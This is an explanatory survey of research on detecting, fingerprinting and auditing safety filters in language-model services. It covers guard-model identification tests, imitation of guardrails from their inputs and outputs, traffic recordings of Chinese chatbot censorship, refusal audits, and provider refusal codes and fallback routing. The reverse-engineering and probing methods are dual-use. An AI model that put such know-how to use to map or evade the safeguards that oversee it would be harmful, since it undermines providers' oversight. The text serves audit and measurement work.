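Suppose 50 of the 100 replies are blocks and 50 are the model's own refusals. If the method labels 50 replies as blocks and is right about 49 of them, its precision, recall and F1 score are all 98%. Low precision or low recall reduces the F1 score. A method that labelled all 100 replies as blocks would have 100% recall but 50% precision, giving an F1 score of 67%.

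The experiment's average F1 score was 98%. The separation was perfect for five of the nine filters, so if the average is over all nine, the other four averaged about 95%.

An F1 score measured in a laboratory doesn't carry over directly to a live service, because precision depends on how common blocks are. Suppose the method finds 98% of the blocks and mislabels 2% of the model's refusals, as in the example with 50 of each. In a service where filters produce only 20 out of every 1,000 refusals, it would find about 20 blocks and also mislabel about 20 of the model's 980 refusals as blocks. Half of its "block" labels would be wrong, and its F1 score would fall to about 66%.

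The fingerprint also applies to only one system. Zhang and colleagues point out that an outsider has to probe each service before sorting its refusals, and even then can only estimate what the operator can count exactly. If the operator changes the block message, the outsider may have to start again.

### Testing for a named filter

A tester may already suspect that a system uses a particular filter. For instance, the filter's developer may want to know whether a company is using it without permission. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this situation. The tester needs a copy of the suspected filter, called the *candidate*, so the method suits filters that anyone can download. The four candidates in the paper were WildGuard and three versions of Llama Guard.

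The test relies on probes that the candidate wrongly flags as unsafe, while other filters and the models themselves accept them. If a service refuses these probes, the candidate is a much better explanation than its rivals. The tester first runs the probes through the tester's own copy of the candidate and notes the share it flags, r_t. The tester then sends the same probes to the service and notes the share it refuses, r. The *match score* compares the two:

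match score = (min(r, r_t) / r_t)^λ

The exponent λ is 2 in the experiments, and a score above 0.5 counts as a match. Suppose the candidate flags 90% of the probes. If the service refuses 45% of them, the ratio of refusals to flags is 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5, and the score is 0.5² = 0.25, which is not a match. If it refuses 70%, the ratio is about 0.78 and the score about 0.60, which is a match. The exponent makes the test stricter by raising the ratio needed for a score of 0.5 from 0.5 to about 0.71.

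The formula takes the smaller of r and r_t, so the score can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 whenever the service refuses at least as often as the candidate would. A service that refuses everything (r = 1) therefore scores (r_t / r_t)² = 1 for every candidate. A tester should therefore also send ordinary questions and probes for other candidates. If the service refuses those too, a score of 1 doesn't show which filter it uses.

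Yang and colleagues built 11 systems around each of two models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. One system had no filter and each of the other ten had a different one. They did this for input filters and again for output filters. The test was correct for every candidate in every system. In the input test with Llama 3.1, the system with WildGuard scored 1.00 on the WildGuard probes, and no other system scored above 0.05.

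A match can identify a family of filters rather than a single product. Two versions of Aegis, a filter its developers made by further training Llama Guard, scored 1.00 and 0.81 on the Llama Guard probes. Yang and colleagues count these as correct results because their test is meant to detect whether a service uses the candidate filter or one derived from it. This is useful to a developer who suspects unauthorised copying, but less useful for predicting the filter's decisions, since further training can change them.

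Output filters are harder to test than input filters because they read the model's answer. The model has to reproduce the probe in that answer, and the result depends on how faithfully it does so. In one output test, a system with Llama Guard 3 scored 0.44 on the probes for Llama Guard 2, not far below the 0.5 needed for a match. The same pair scored 0.22 in the input test.

Yang and colleagues also tried their method without requiring that other filters accept the probes for Llama Guard 3. A system with WildGuard then refused 86% of those probes, while Llama Guard 3 itself flagged 98%. This gives a match score of (0.86 / 0.98)², or about 0.77, so the test would falsely detect Llama Guard 3 in a system that doesn't contain it.

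A similar error occurred when the probes were made without starting from ordinary questions. The system with Llama Guard 3 refused 92% of these probes, and three systems with other filters refused between 78% and 98%. A refusal was therefore about as likely with the wrong filter as with the right one (a likelihood ratio close to 1). With the complete method, the system with Llama Guard 3 refused 66% of the probes and the other three refused at most 4%, so a refusal was at least 16 times as likely with the right filter.

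### Imitating a filter's decisions

*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack (2025)* reports that an outsider with modest resources can use a filter's inputs and outputs to build an imitation that closely approximates its decisions.

An imitation of a filter doesn't reveal the original's mechanism or scores, because filters that work differently can make the same decisions. It can still help predict decisions on texts similar to those used to build it. The two may disagree on other kinds of text, and detecting this would require new queries to the original.

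### What laboratory systems leave out

In the laboratory, the researchers used filters they could obtain and install, but large providers often build their own. Yang and colleagues leave out filters based on fixed rules and say that identifying a fully proprietary one is a harder problem. If all four of their candidate filters had low match scores for a service, the service could be using a different filter or none.

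Hackett and Garraghan's method doesn't require a list of candidates, but the tester still has to guess what the filter looks for. If the only rule in a shop's chatbot filter is against discussing heavy metal, 30 prompts about prompt injection, jailbreaks and toxic language will probably never trigger it. The test would find no difference, even though the filter works.

Real services also have more layers than the systems in most of these experiments. Hackett and Garraghan's systems had one added filter each. Yang and colleagues built 36 systems by pairing each of six input options (five filters or none) with each of the same six options for the output, and their test again made no mistakes. None of these systems modeled a service that combines a cascade, a fallback model and an operator's own instructions. If a fallback model answers a flagged request, there may be no block message to fingerprint.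 Zhang and colleagues likewise limit their exact count to filters that block, since a filter that rewrites a request or an answer leaves no fixed message to count.

A provider's own filter may still act on a control to which researchers have added no filter. When Zhang and colleagues sent one set of disguised harmful requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, they received empty replies to between 82% and 93% of them, whichever safeguards they had added. They attribute this to a content filter in Anthropic's service. Hackett and Garraghan used the same model, so that filter may have affected their controls too. Researchers could then mistake a block by a filter they don't control for a refusal by the model. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by running openly available models on their own machines.

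Commercial services also change while researchers study them. Zhang and colleagues repeated 18 measurements on different days with the same settings. The share of requests that led to a harmful answer varied by up to 10 percentage points, with a median of 2. A tester who sends harmless prompts on Monday and triggering ones on Friday may mistake a change in the service for the effect of a filter. Mixing the two kinds of prompt in a single session reduces this risk.

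Finally, the filters in these experiments were not disguised. A provider could return the same status code for blocks and refusals, have the answering model write every block message, and delay fast replies. Each step would weaken one of the signals that Hackett and Garraghan measured. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* recommends that providers watch for series of requests that look like probing, obscure or withhold the replies to them, and keep changing the filter's rules. If a tester triggered such a defence, the replies might differ from those that ordinary customers get to the same requests.

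## Observing deployed services: network traffic and refusal audits

Researchers can't choose which filter runs in somebody else's live service, but they can record everything the service sends to their computer. The recording often contains more than the screen shows, because the web page's code determines which parts of the data appear. For example, if the server sends an answer and then a command to remove it, the recording contains both.

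Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), recorded network traffic from five Chinese chat services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. Chinese rules forbid these services from generating content that may harm national security, so their filters act often enough to study. With three experts on Chinese information controls, the researchers wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. From 9 to 16 March 2025, a program typed each of the 240 questions into each service five times, opening a new chat every time so that earlier questions couldn't affect the answer. The researchers decrypted their own browser's traffic and compared it with the text on the screen.

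### The order of events

These services send a reply as a series of small messages. Normally, the server first reports any web search and sends the results, then sends the answer a few words at a time. The point where a block interrupts this series shows roughly at which stage the block occurred.

| Type of block | What the browser has received before the block | Services |
|---|---|---|
| Input block | No search data and no answer text | All five |
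| Search-stage block | Search terms or search results, but no answer text | Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Kimi |
| Output block | Part or all of the answer | All five |

One of the questions was "Who is the leader of China?" In one run, Qwen's server sent a complete answer that named Xi Jinping, and the page then replaced it with a warning that the output text might contain inappropriate content. The recorded traffic shows that the model answered the question and another component blocked the answer. Qwen's warning refers to the output, but DeepSeek's input blocks, output blocks and trained refusals all look the same on the screen, so an observer can distinguish them only by examining the traffic.

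DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen label their blocks in the traffic. For Doubao and Baidu-Chat, the researchers had to infer blocks from several clues. When Doubao blocks a question, its refusal arrives all at once instead of word by word, along with a pop-up that suggests another topic. When Baidu-Chat blocks an answer, the server sends all of it, but the page displays only the beginning, sometimes just a word or two. A slow browser could produce the same effect, so the researchers checked whether it recurred for the same questions. These classifications are less certain than those based on explicit labels.

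Qwen and Baidu-Chat also sometimes displayed a warning but left the answer on the screen, which is a visible flag without a block.

The next table gives the number of questions that each service blocked in at least one of the five runs.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
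| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

The researchers chose the questions to provoke blocks, so the totals don't measure how often these services block ordinary requests. A low total also doesn't mean that a service is less restrictive, because if training makes a model avoid a topic, the output filter has nothing to flag.

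### Why output blocks look random

Input blocks were very consistent. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao repeated theirs in all five runs. Qwen, for example, blocked 33 questions at the input stage a total of 165 times, which is exactly five times each. Output blocks varied much more. Of 349 questions with at least one output block, only 29 had one in all five runs. (The 349 exceeds 240 because a question counts separately for each service.)

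A filter with a fixed rule can produce this difference. An input filter reads the same question in every run, but an output filter reads a new answer each time, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Suppose an output filter flags every answer that names a certain politician, and 60% of the answers to a question do so. The chance that it blocks all five answers is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, while the chance that it blocks at least one is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. The question would almost certainly be listed as blocked, but rarely as consistently blocked. Someone who asked it only once would have a 40% chance of seeing an ordinary answer.

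The observed share, 29 of 349, is also about 8%, but the questions need not all have had a trigger rate of 60%. Kimi blocked answers to 82 questions 203 times, or about 2.5 times per question. If all 82 had been equally likely to trigger the filter, about 2 of them would have triggered it in every run. In fact 8 did, so some questions must trigger the filter far more reliably than others. It is hard to answer "Who is the leader of China?" without naming Xi Jinping, and DeepSeek blocked its answer to that question in at least four of five runs in each language.

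Some of the variation might also arise because the filter is itself a language model whose verdicts vary, or because the service checks only some of its answers. The recordings include the text that arrived before each block, so they can help test these explanations. If the blocked answers to a question share a name that the delivered answers lack, a fixed rule is the better explanation.

### What the traffic still hides

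A recording of network traffic can show that a filter stopped an answer, but not which rule the answer broke or what score it received. Some services send internal codes that come close to providing this information. Doubao's traffic includes a field called `inner_risk_process_type` with values from 0 to 13, and every block had the value 1, 5, 6 or 13. The numbers may stand for kinds of risk or kinds of response, but the traffic doesn't include a key that explains them.

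Indirect evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the services' input filters use keyword lists. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao blocked exactly the same questions in Simplified and Traditional Chinese but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two questions about disputed territories in English and usually answered them in Chinese. Ablove and colleagues also tested parts of the blocked questions and found that each question contained at least one combination of words that triggered the block on its own. Separate keyword lists for English and Chinese would produce these results. A classifier that responds to meaning should treat translations more alike, though uneven training data could also make it inconsistent across languages.

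In DeepSeek and Qwen, the text that arrived before an output block was on average nearly as long as a normal answer. This suggests that the check runs some time after the text is generated, or that the forbidden material often comes late in the answer.

The order of events is also limited evidence because it shows when the block reached the browser, not when the filter produced its result. If a filter takes two seconds to check the question and the search results arrive after one, the recording would suggest that the block happened at the search stage, even though the filter had checked only the question.

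Search also complicates the comparison. Excluding input blocks, DeepSeek answered 88.3% of the time when it skipped the search and only 22.4% when it completed one. The web results may have brought forbidden material into the answers, or the service may have searched mainly when the question was more sensitive. Because DeepSeek decided when to search, these figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

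Network traffic also does not show what a model leaves out or distorts because of its training. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had lost his post, four of the five answers acknowledged his dismissal and one described a normal rotation of officials. They attribute that one answer to training and do not count it as a block.

These results describe the services as of March 2025. The companies changed each of the five either earlier that year or soon afterward, so the totals do not apply to current versions.

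### Sorting refusals by their appearance

Most audits of live services record only the reply, so they have to sort refusals by what they look like. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, distinguish three types:

- An *error refusal* is an error message about moderation that arrives instead of an answer.
- A *canned refusal* is a refusal whose exact text appears in at least a set number of responses.
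- A *generated refusal* is any other refusal. A second language model identifies these by comparing each response with a Wikipedia page on the subject.

The audit covered 14 models and 2,371 political figures. It used the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the person's name, in the six official languages of the United Nations. Of 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals. With some providers, refusals and omissions were much more common for figures from the provider's own country, which is evidence about what the safeguards cover.

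Noels and colleagues infer how a service refuses from what it refuses by assuming that error and canned refusals come from moderation rules outside the model, and that generated refusals come from the model's training. This assumption is reasonable for errors, because the software around a model has to produce them, but weaker for canned text.

The Chinese traffic recordings are evidence against inferring an external filter from identically worded refusals. DeepSeek returned one refusal in exactly the same words 36 times, and the traffic showed no block each time. Doubao likewise repeated one sentence 9 times, and Kimi repeated another 8 times. Ablove and colleagues classify all of these as refusals by the models. An audit based only on the replies would count DeepSeek's 36 as canned and attribute them to an external filter, as long as the minimum number of identical replies it required was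 36 or lower.

The traffic can't completely rule out a filter, because a server could replace an answer with a fixed sentence before sending anything, then stream that sentence like ordinary text. But DeepSeek labelled its other blocks, so this explanation would require a second, hidden filter in the same service.

Canned text is therefore evidence for a filter, but the evidence is weaker when the model often repeats its own wording. If filters use identical wording 95% of the time and a particular model does so in 30% of its own refusals, a canned refusal has a likelihood ratio of only about 3 in favour of the filter. The audit will also miscount a filter's blocks as generated refusals if the filter uses a language model to write a new message for each block.

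Noels and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of Google's filters. In an earlier dataset, Gemini had answered prompts with its adjustable filters turned off, and the researchers repeated those prompts with the filters at their default setting. However, the two sets of answers came from different models, an experimental version of Gemini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a difference between them could come from the filters or from the change of model.

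### Asking from another country

Researchers can learn more from an audit if they change one condition and keep the rest the same. For example, to find out whether a service treats countries differently, they can send the same requests through a VPN, which relays them through a server in another country so that the requests appear to come from there.

In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues used VPN servers in 12 countries and collected over 700,000 responses from 15 models. They prompted the models in 13 languages, with statements and questions from a collection of 1,118 on politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and other sensitive subjects. Eight of the models ran on their providers' servers, so only these could respond to the user's location. The researchers ran the others, and a second copy of DeepSeek's model, on their own machines. They call outright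 refusals *hard moderation* and use *soft moderation* for evasive or incomplete answers, heavy disclaimers and false information.

The largest differences were in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which moderated German political statements about 74% more often when the request came from India than when it came from Brazil, and 45% more often than when it came from Germany. These figures are relative, so a 74% increase could mean a rise from 5% to 8.7% or from 40% to about 70%.

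Lipphardt and colleagues interpret such differences as geographic bias in moderation. Their comparison only partly isolates the effect of the request's apparent location. They asked each question once per location, so some of the variation comes from the model's ordinary randomness. For each country and subject, they used ten fixed statements and up to ten more that a program drew at random, so two locations did not necessarily receive the same set. A provider may also serve different regions from different data centres, which might not all run the same version. A VPN does not change the country where the user registered the account, so the comparison could miss rules that depend on the account.

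Availability can also distort comparisons between countries. The Russian location had the most moderation overall, but the OpenAI and Google models were unavailable there, which left DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 2. Across the study, Claude had the highest moderation rate, 38.37%, and GPT-4.1 had the lowest, 20.62%. If the Russian figure is an average over the available models, it would be high even if no model treated Russian requests differently. A fair comparison would include only models available in both countries.

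Location seems to have mattered little for the Chinese services, at least outside mainland China. Ablove and colleagues repeated their test from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025. In all three places, the traffic had the same format and the input blocks were as consistent as in the main experiment.

Soft moderation also varied by language, appearing in 14.3% of responses in German and 24.9% in Zulu. Filters might apply different rules in each language, but models have also seen much less Zulu than German text, so a vague answer in Zulu may reflect poor command of the language. Lipphardt and colleagues mention gaps in the training data and intentional bias as possible explanations.

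Comparing the two copies of DeepSeek's model is a more direct way to look for a provider's filter, because the copy on the researchers' machines runs outside the company's service. The local copy's rate of soft moderation was 15.2% higher, in relative terms, than the online version's. The online service could still filter more, because the researchers counted a response as hard moderation whenever both labels applied, so a filter that turns evasive answers into refusals would lower the soft rate. The two copies may also have differed in software and default settings.

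The moderated responses were on average about half as long as the others and arrived faster. Lipphardt and colleagues infer that filters act early. A short trained refusal would also arrive quickly, as the laboratory experiments on timing showed, so speed alone does not support this inference.

### The app and the API

Many audits send requests through an API, the interface for software developers, but draw conclusions about the public chat service. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two give the same results. During one week in October 2025, they sent 100 sensitive statements from California to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, through both the API and the website. They compared the 400 responses in pairs. Two of the researchers assessed the pairs jointly, and GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged them.

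The table gives the number of statements, out of 100, for which each judge considered one version more moderated than the other. For the rest, the judge saw no difference.

| Judge | Gemini: API more moderated | Gemini: website more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 42 | 5 | 78 |

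Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites consistently apply stricter moderation. All three judges' results lean in that direction, but the size of the effect depends almost entirely on the judge, and only Claude's results are clearly beyond chance. The third judge's splits were 6 to 4 and 3 to 1. If the interface made no difference, splits at least that uneven would occur by chance about 75% and 63% of the time, respectively. For GPT-4o's splits, the figures are 12% and 47%.

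Claude's verdicts on ChatGPT matched the human annotators' in just 14 of 100 cases. Even two judges who assigned their labels at random would sometimes agree. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judges agreed in 14% of cases, and given how often each used each label, they would have agreed in about 10.5% by chance. Kappa is (0.14 − 0.105) / (1 − 0.105), or about 0.04, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Claude may have been reacting to something other than moderation. For example, ChatGPT's answers on the website were about twice as long as those from the API, and a longer answer has more room for cautions even if it withholds nothing.

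The researchers also used a classifier they had trained to label individual responses. For ChatGPT, it labelled 86% of the website's answers and 26% of the API's as moderated. For Gemini, it labelled more of the API's answers as moderated (89%) than the website's (78%). The averages across both services, 82% for the websites and 58% for the APIs, make the website look stricter for both.

Even a clear difference between the website and the API would not have identified a filter, because a website may add the company's own instructions, search the web or use a different version of the model. The study also added the sentence "You are an expert at responding to statements" to every request. In the API this was a system instruction, which models may give more weight than a user's message, but on the website it was part of the message. The researchers sent each statement only once through each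 interface, so they could not measure how much answers from the same interface vary. They acknowledge that outside tests can't determine whether the differences come from deliberate policy or technical constraints, and that a control set of harmless statements would have strengthened the design.

### The same questions at a later date

Repeated audits can find changes that a single audit would miss. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman to do this. Every two weeks, it prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. It uses fixed versions of the pages, so later edits to Wikipedia cannot affect the results. It also runs the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that OpenAI offers separately from its language models.

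In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, and the moderation endpoint flagged 2.4%. The rates varied widely by subject. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on topics sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4% of them.

Some refusal rates changed suddenly. GPT-4.1's rate for pages on Israel's global image, for example, rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such increase. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have changed its policy for one model under outside pressure. But they had collected only about ten pages per topic, so the rise may amount to four pages. With 52 categories and several models tracked, a few jumps of this size could also occur by chance.

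In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, which came from two pages, and GPT-4.1's rate rose to 30% about a week later. The researchers checked GPT-4.1's behaviour by sending it four pages 100 times each:

| Wikipedia page | Result before the check | Explicit refusals in 100 repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| "History of abortion" | Regularly refused | 100 |
| "Abortion" | Newly refused | 88 |
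| "Anti-abortion movements" | Not refused | 75 |
| "Skilled worker" (unrelated) | Not refused | 0 |

The third page shows that a single request can mislead. At a refusal rate of 75%, a monitor that sends one request per date would record the page as allowed a quarter of the time. But the page had also passed four earlier checks in a row, which would happen only about 0.4% of the time if the rate had been 75% all along. This supports the view that something had changed, and Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals of abortion content probably increased. Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication at about the same time, but the researchers call any link speculation.

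The amount of variation also differed between companies. In 173 cases, GPT-4.1 sometimes refused and sometimes repeated the same page, while DeepSeek did so for only 7 pages in English and 3 in Chinese. DeepSeek often refused with an error code instead of a sentence. An input filter that always treats the same text the same way would explain both the error codes and the low variation, and the traffic recordings also showed that DeepSeek's input blocks were consistent.

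A comparison over time keeps the requests the same, but anything else about the service may have changed between two dates, including the model behind an unchanged name. The measurement can change as well. From 15 August 2025, when a model returned a message that a page was too long, AI Watchman shortened the page and tried again, so some refusals counted before that date would not have been counted after it.

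Repeating every request would make the results more reliable, but one round of requests to GPT-5 cost between $150 and $210, so a hundred rounds would cost between $15,000 and $21,000.

### How counts of refusals go wrong

All of these audits depend on a method for recognising refusals. The simplest is to search for phrases such as "I can't repeat". AI Watchman uses a separate list of phrases for each model, which the researchers compiled by reading the model's first set of responses. The list for GPT-4.1 was almost useless for GPT-5, whose refusals are worded differently, so they had to write a new one. If a provider changes the wording between two dates, an audit using the old list will show a fall in refusals that never happened. The search can also count a correct response as a refusal, for instance when the model repeats a page that contains one of the phrases.

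Phrase lists miss refusals that are not explicit. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it instead stated that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Other models agreed to repeat a text but stopped partway through, or summarized it without the sensitive details. AI Watchman's refusal rates leave out all such responses, so GPT-5's lower rate may partly reflect a shift toward less obvious refusals.

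Most of the difference between the two models' refusal rates comes from refusals that cited the length of the text. These made up about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5% of GPT-5's. Excluding them lowers the rates from 3.9% and 1.2% to roughly 1.2% and 1.1%. It isn't clear which comparison is fairer. GPT-4.1 successfully repeated more than 380 pages that were longer than one it had called too long, so length may not have been the real reason.

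Language-model judges can recognise refusals in any wording, but different judges can classify the same response differently. In the study of 12 countries, three judges gave fairly similar rates of outright refusal for the same responses, between 7.1% and 9.8%. The rate of soft moderation was 15.7% with Gemini as the judge and 16.7% with GPT-4.1 mini, but 53.9% with the researchers' own classifier. In one disputed case, a Gemini model had replied to a hostile statement about gay people by disagreeing and giving reasons. Only the classifier labelled this reply as moderation. The reply expresses disapproval but withholds no information, so it is not evidence of a filter.

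The classifier's training may explain part of the gap. Many of its examples of unmoderated text were answers to harmless prompts such as "Today's weather is sunny", while many of its moderated examples were answers to provocative prompts. It could therefore have learned to recognise sensitive subjects as well as evasive answers. Two findings suggest that this is not the full explanation. The classifier flagged only 13.2% of the answers from WizardLM, a model without guardrails that received the same kinds of statements. Human annotators also checked more than 12,000 of the classifier's labels and found 91% of them accurate.

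Safety filters can also block the models that researchers use to judge outputs. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to use Gemini as a third judge in their comparison of websites and APIs, but the Gemini API blocked every attempt, citing safety reasons.

As with fingerprints, false alarms can make up much of a judge's count when refusals are rare. If 3% of responses are refusals, a judge that finds 95% of them and mislabels 2% of ordinary answers will report a rate of 0.95 × 3% + 0.02 × 97%, or about 4.8%. An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can correct the result:

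true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (4.8% − 2%) / (95% − 2%), or 3%. To estimate the two error rates, the auditor has to label a random sample of responses by hand, separately for each group in the comparison. If the judge mislabels 2% of ordinary answers from an API as refusals but 6% of the longer ones from a website, the measured refusal rate will be higher on the website even if the true rates are equal.

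## What services disclose about their filters

An auditor who counts refusals from the wording of replies needs a judge to classify the replies, and has to estimate and correct for the judge's errors. The provider already knows which refusals came from its filter and can report this in a single field of the response.

Anthropic sends such a field, and its developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* describes what an application receives when one of the company's safety classifiers declines a request. In late November 2026, this applied to six models, from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.1.

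### A refusal code

In the documentation's example, an application sends a request to Claude Fable 5 and a classifier declines it. These are the main fields of the response:

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP status | 200 | The exchange worked technically |
| `model` | `claude-fable-5` | The model that handled the request |
| `content` | Empty | There is no answer text |
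| `stop_reason` | `refusal` | A safety classifier declined the request |
| `category` | `cyber` | The policy area |
| `explanation` | One sentence about cyber harm | A description for people to read |
| `output_tokens` | 0 | The refusal came before any output |

The stop reason shows whether a refusal came from a filter or from the model's training, which the refusal's text does not establish. A trained refusal should have the usual stop reason, `end_turn`, like any other answer. As long as Anthropic sets the field as it describes, a program that reads the stop reason therefore avoids the false labels that fingerprinting produces when blocks are rare.

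Other parts of the response are less reliable for detecting these refusals. The status code is 200, the same as for an ordinary answer, and Anthropic warns that monitoring based on error rates will miss them. The wording of the explanation can change, so a list of phrases based on it could stop working.

The category has five possible values, or it can be null:

| Category | What the request might involve | Charged if refused before any output |
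|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Malware or exploit development | No |
| `bio` | Dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Development of competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Copying the model's internal reasoning into the answer | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other areas of the usage policy | No |
| null | No named category | No |

A null category is not an error. It means that a classifier acted in an area that Anthropic doesn't name.

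### What the code leaves out

The code shows that a filter exists and roughly what it covers, but it doesn't include a score, threshold or specific rule. The service returns the same `cyber` code for a request that barely crossed the threshold as for one that scored far above it.

The category given for a flag doesn't identify the text that caused it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Someone who asks for a summary of a web page could therefore trigger a classifier with a passage they have never seen. Anthropic also says it is adding account trust signals to these safeguards. If two accounts get different results for the same request, the category won't show whether the account was the reason.

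The category is also a reason the provider gives for its own decision, so Le Merrer and Trédan's proof applies to it. A user cannot confirm from a single response that the stated category was the real cause.

Anthropic charges for early refusals in three categories to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose those three because they produce few false positives, which suggests that false positives are more of a problem in the cyber and general categories. But the developer documentation refers to low *volumes* of false positives, while the help page refers to the lowest *rates*, and neither gives a figure. A category that few people ask about can have a low volume of false positives even if its classifier misjudges a large share of the harmless requests it checks.

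### When another model answers

When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's app, another model answers by default and the user sees a notice. In the API, the developer gets a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. Counting refusals would therefore make the API look stricter, even if the same classifier had flagged the same requests in both.

If a developer has set up a fallback on Anthropic's servers, the switch to another model happens within a single request. In the documentation's example, the answer reads "Hi! How can I help you today?", which gives no sign of the switch. The rest of the response shows that a classifier declined the request to Claude Fable 5 and that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the greeting. The `model` field contains the name of the model that answered, a marker in the content records the handoff and its category, and `usage.iterations` lists each attempt.

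After a fallback, Anthropic keeps a record for about an hour of which model answered, so later turns of the conversation can go straight to that model. This is called *sticky routing*. The table compares the records.

| What happened | Model named in the response | Handoff marker | Record of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requested model answered | Requested model | None | No fallback entry |
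| A classifier declined this turn and another model answered | Fallback model | Present, with the category | An entry for each model |
| Sticky routing sent this turn to the fallback | Fallback model | None | An entry for the fallback only |

Sticky routing can badly distort a count of flags based on model names. In a 20-turn conversation with one flag at turn 5, the fallback model might answer turns 5 to 20. A tester who counted each of those answers as a flag would report 16 flags instead of one. The extra 15 turns might include harmless requests, such as renaming a variable, so the tester would also misjudge what the filter covers.

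Those 15 turns are not evidence of a pass either. The records show that no model declined them, but the requested model never ran on them. Anthropic uses sticky routing to avoid repeat attempts that a classifier would predictably decline, since the flagged message is still in the conversation.

Repeated tests may also not be independent. Anthropic recognises a conversation by a hash, a short code computed from its beginning, so a tester who repeats the same opening within the hour may get the stored routing instead of a fresh check. Sticky routing is not guaranteed, so the requested model can also return without warning.

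A streamed reply can contain text from two models. If a classifier stops Claude Fable 5 partway through, the fallback model continues from the text already streamed. The stream's first message identifies only Fable 5, so a program that reads only that message will attribute the whole answer to Fable 5. Without streaming, the service discards the unfinished text and the fallback model starts over. The reply then begins with the handoff marker, as it would if the classifier had acted before any output, and only the token counts in the record of attempts distinguish the two cases.

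### Refusals in evaluations

These details matter to anyone who measures what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes a testing tool called Inspect. *Fallbacks*, part of Inspect's documentation, warns that a task normally proceeds to scoring after a refusal and typically scores zero, so the refusal looks the same as a genuine failure.

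In a hypothetical example of this error, a model would solve 60 of 100 programming tasks without a filter. A classifier declines 30 of them, and the model solves 60% of the other 70, so it scores 42. If a fallback model takes over the 30 declined tasks and solves 40% of them, the score rises to 54, but it now combines the results of two models. Leaving out the declined tasks gives 42 out of 70, or 60%, which matches the unfiltered score only because the example assumes that the declined tasks were as hard as the rest. A real classifier may flag the hardest hacking tasks most often.

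Inspect can record a refusal as an error instead of a score. By default, the first such error stops the whole evaluation, so UK AISI explains how to add an option that keeps the remaining tasks running. Inspect also records which model served each request. It marks a turn redirected by sticky routing with an empty list of handoffs.

UK AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether the API reports the category of a refusal when a fallback model answers. UK AISI writes that it does not. Anthropic writes that the handoff marker contains the category, and its example shows the value `cyber`. They may disagree partly because the category appears in different places. After a plain refusal, it is in a field called `stop_details`, but in Anthropic's fallback example that field is null and the category is in the marker.

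UK AISI's page may also be partly out of date. According to one passage, a declined attempt costs nothing, but another lists the categories for which Anthropic charges. Anthropic runs the interface and shows the field in an example, so its account is more likely correct. An evaluator can check by inspecting the marker in one real response.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Signals like these exist only if the provider chooses to send them. In June 2026, Anthropic announced a safeguard that would send none.

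Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model for vetted partners, but has additional safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert on Interconnects, quotes the launch announcement, which described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the use of one model's output to train another. Claude Opus 4.8 would answer any request that one of these classifiers flagged, and Anthropic promised to tell the user every time this happened.

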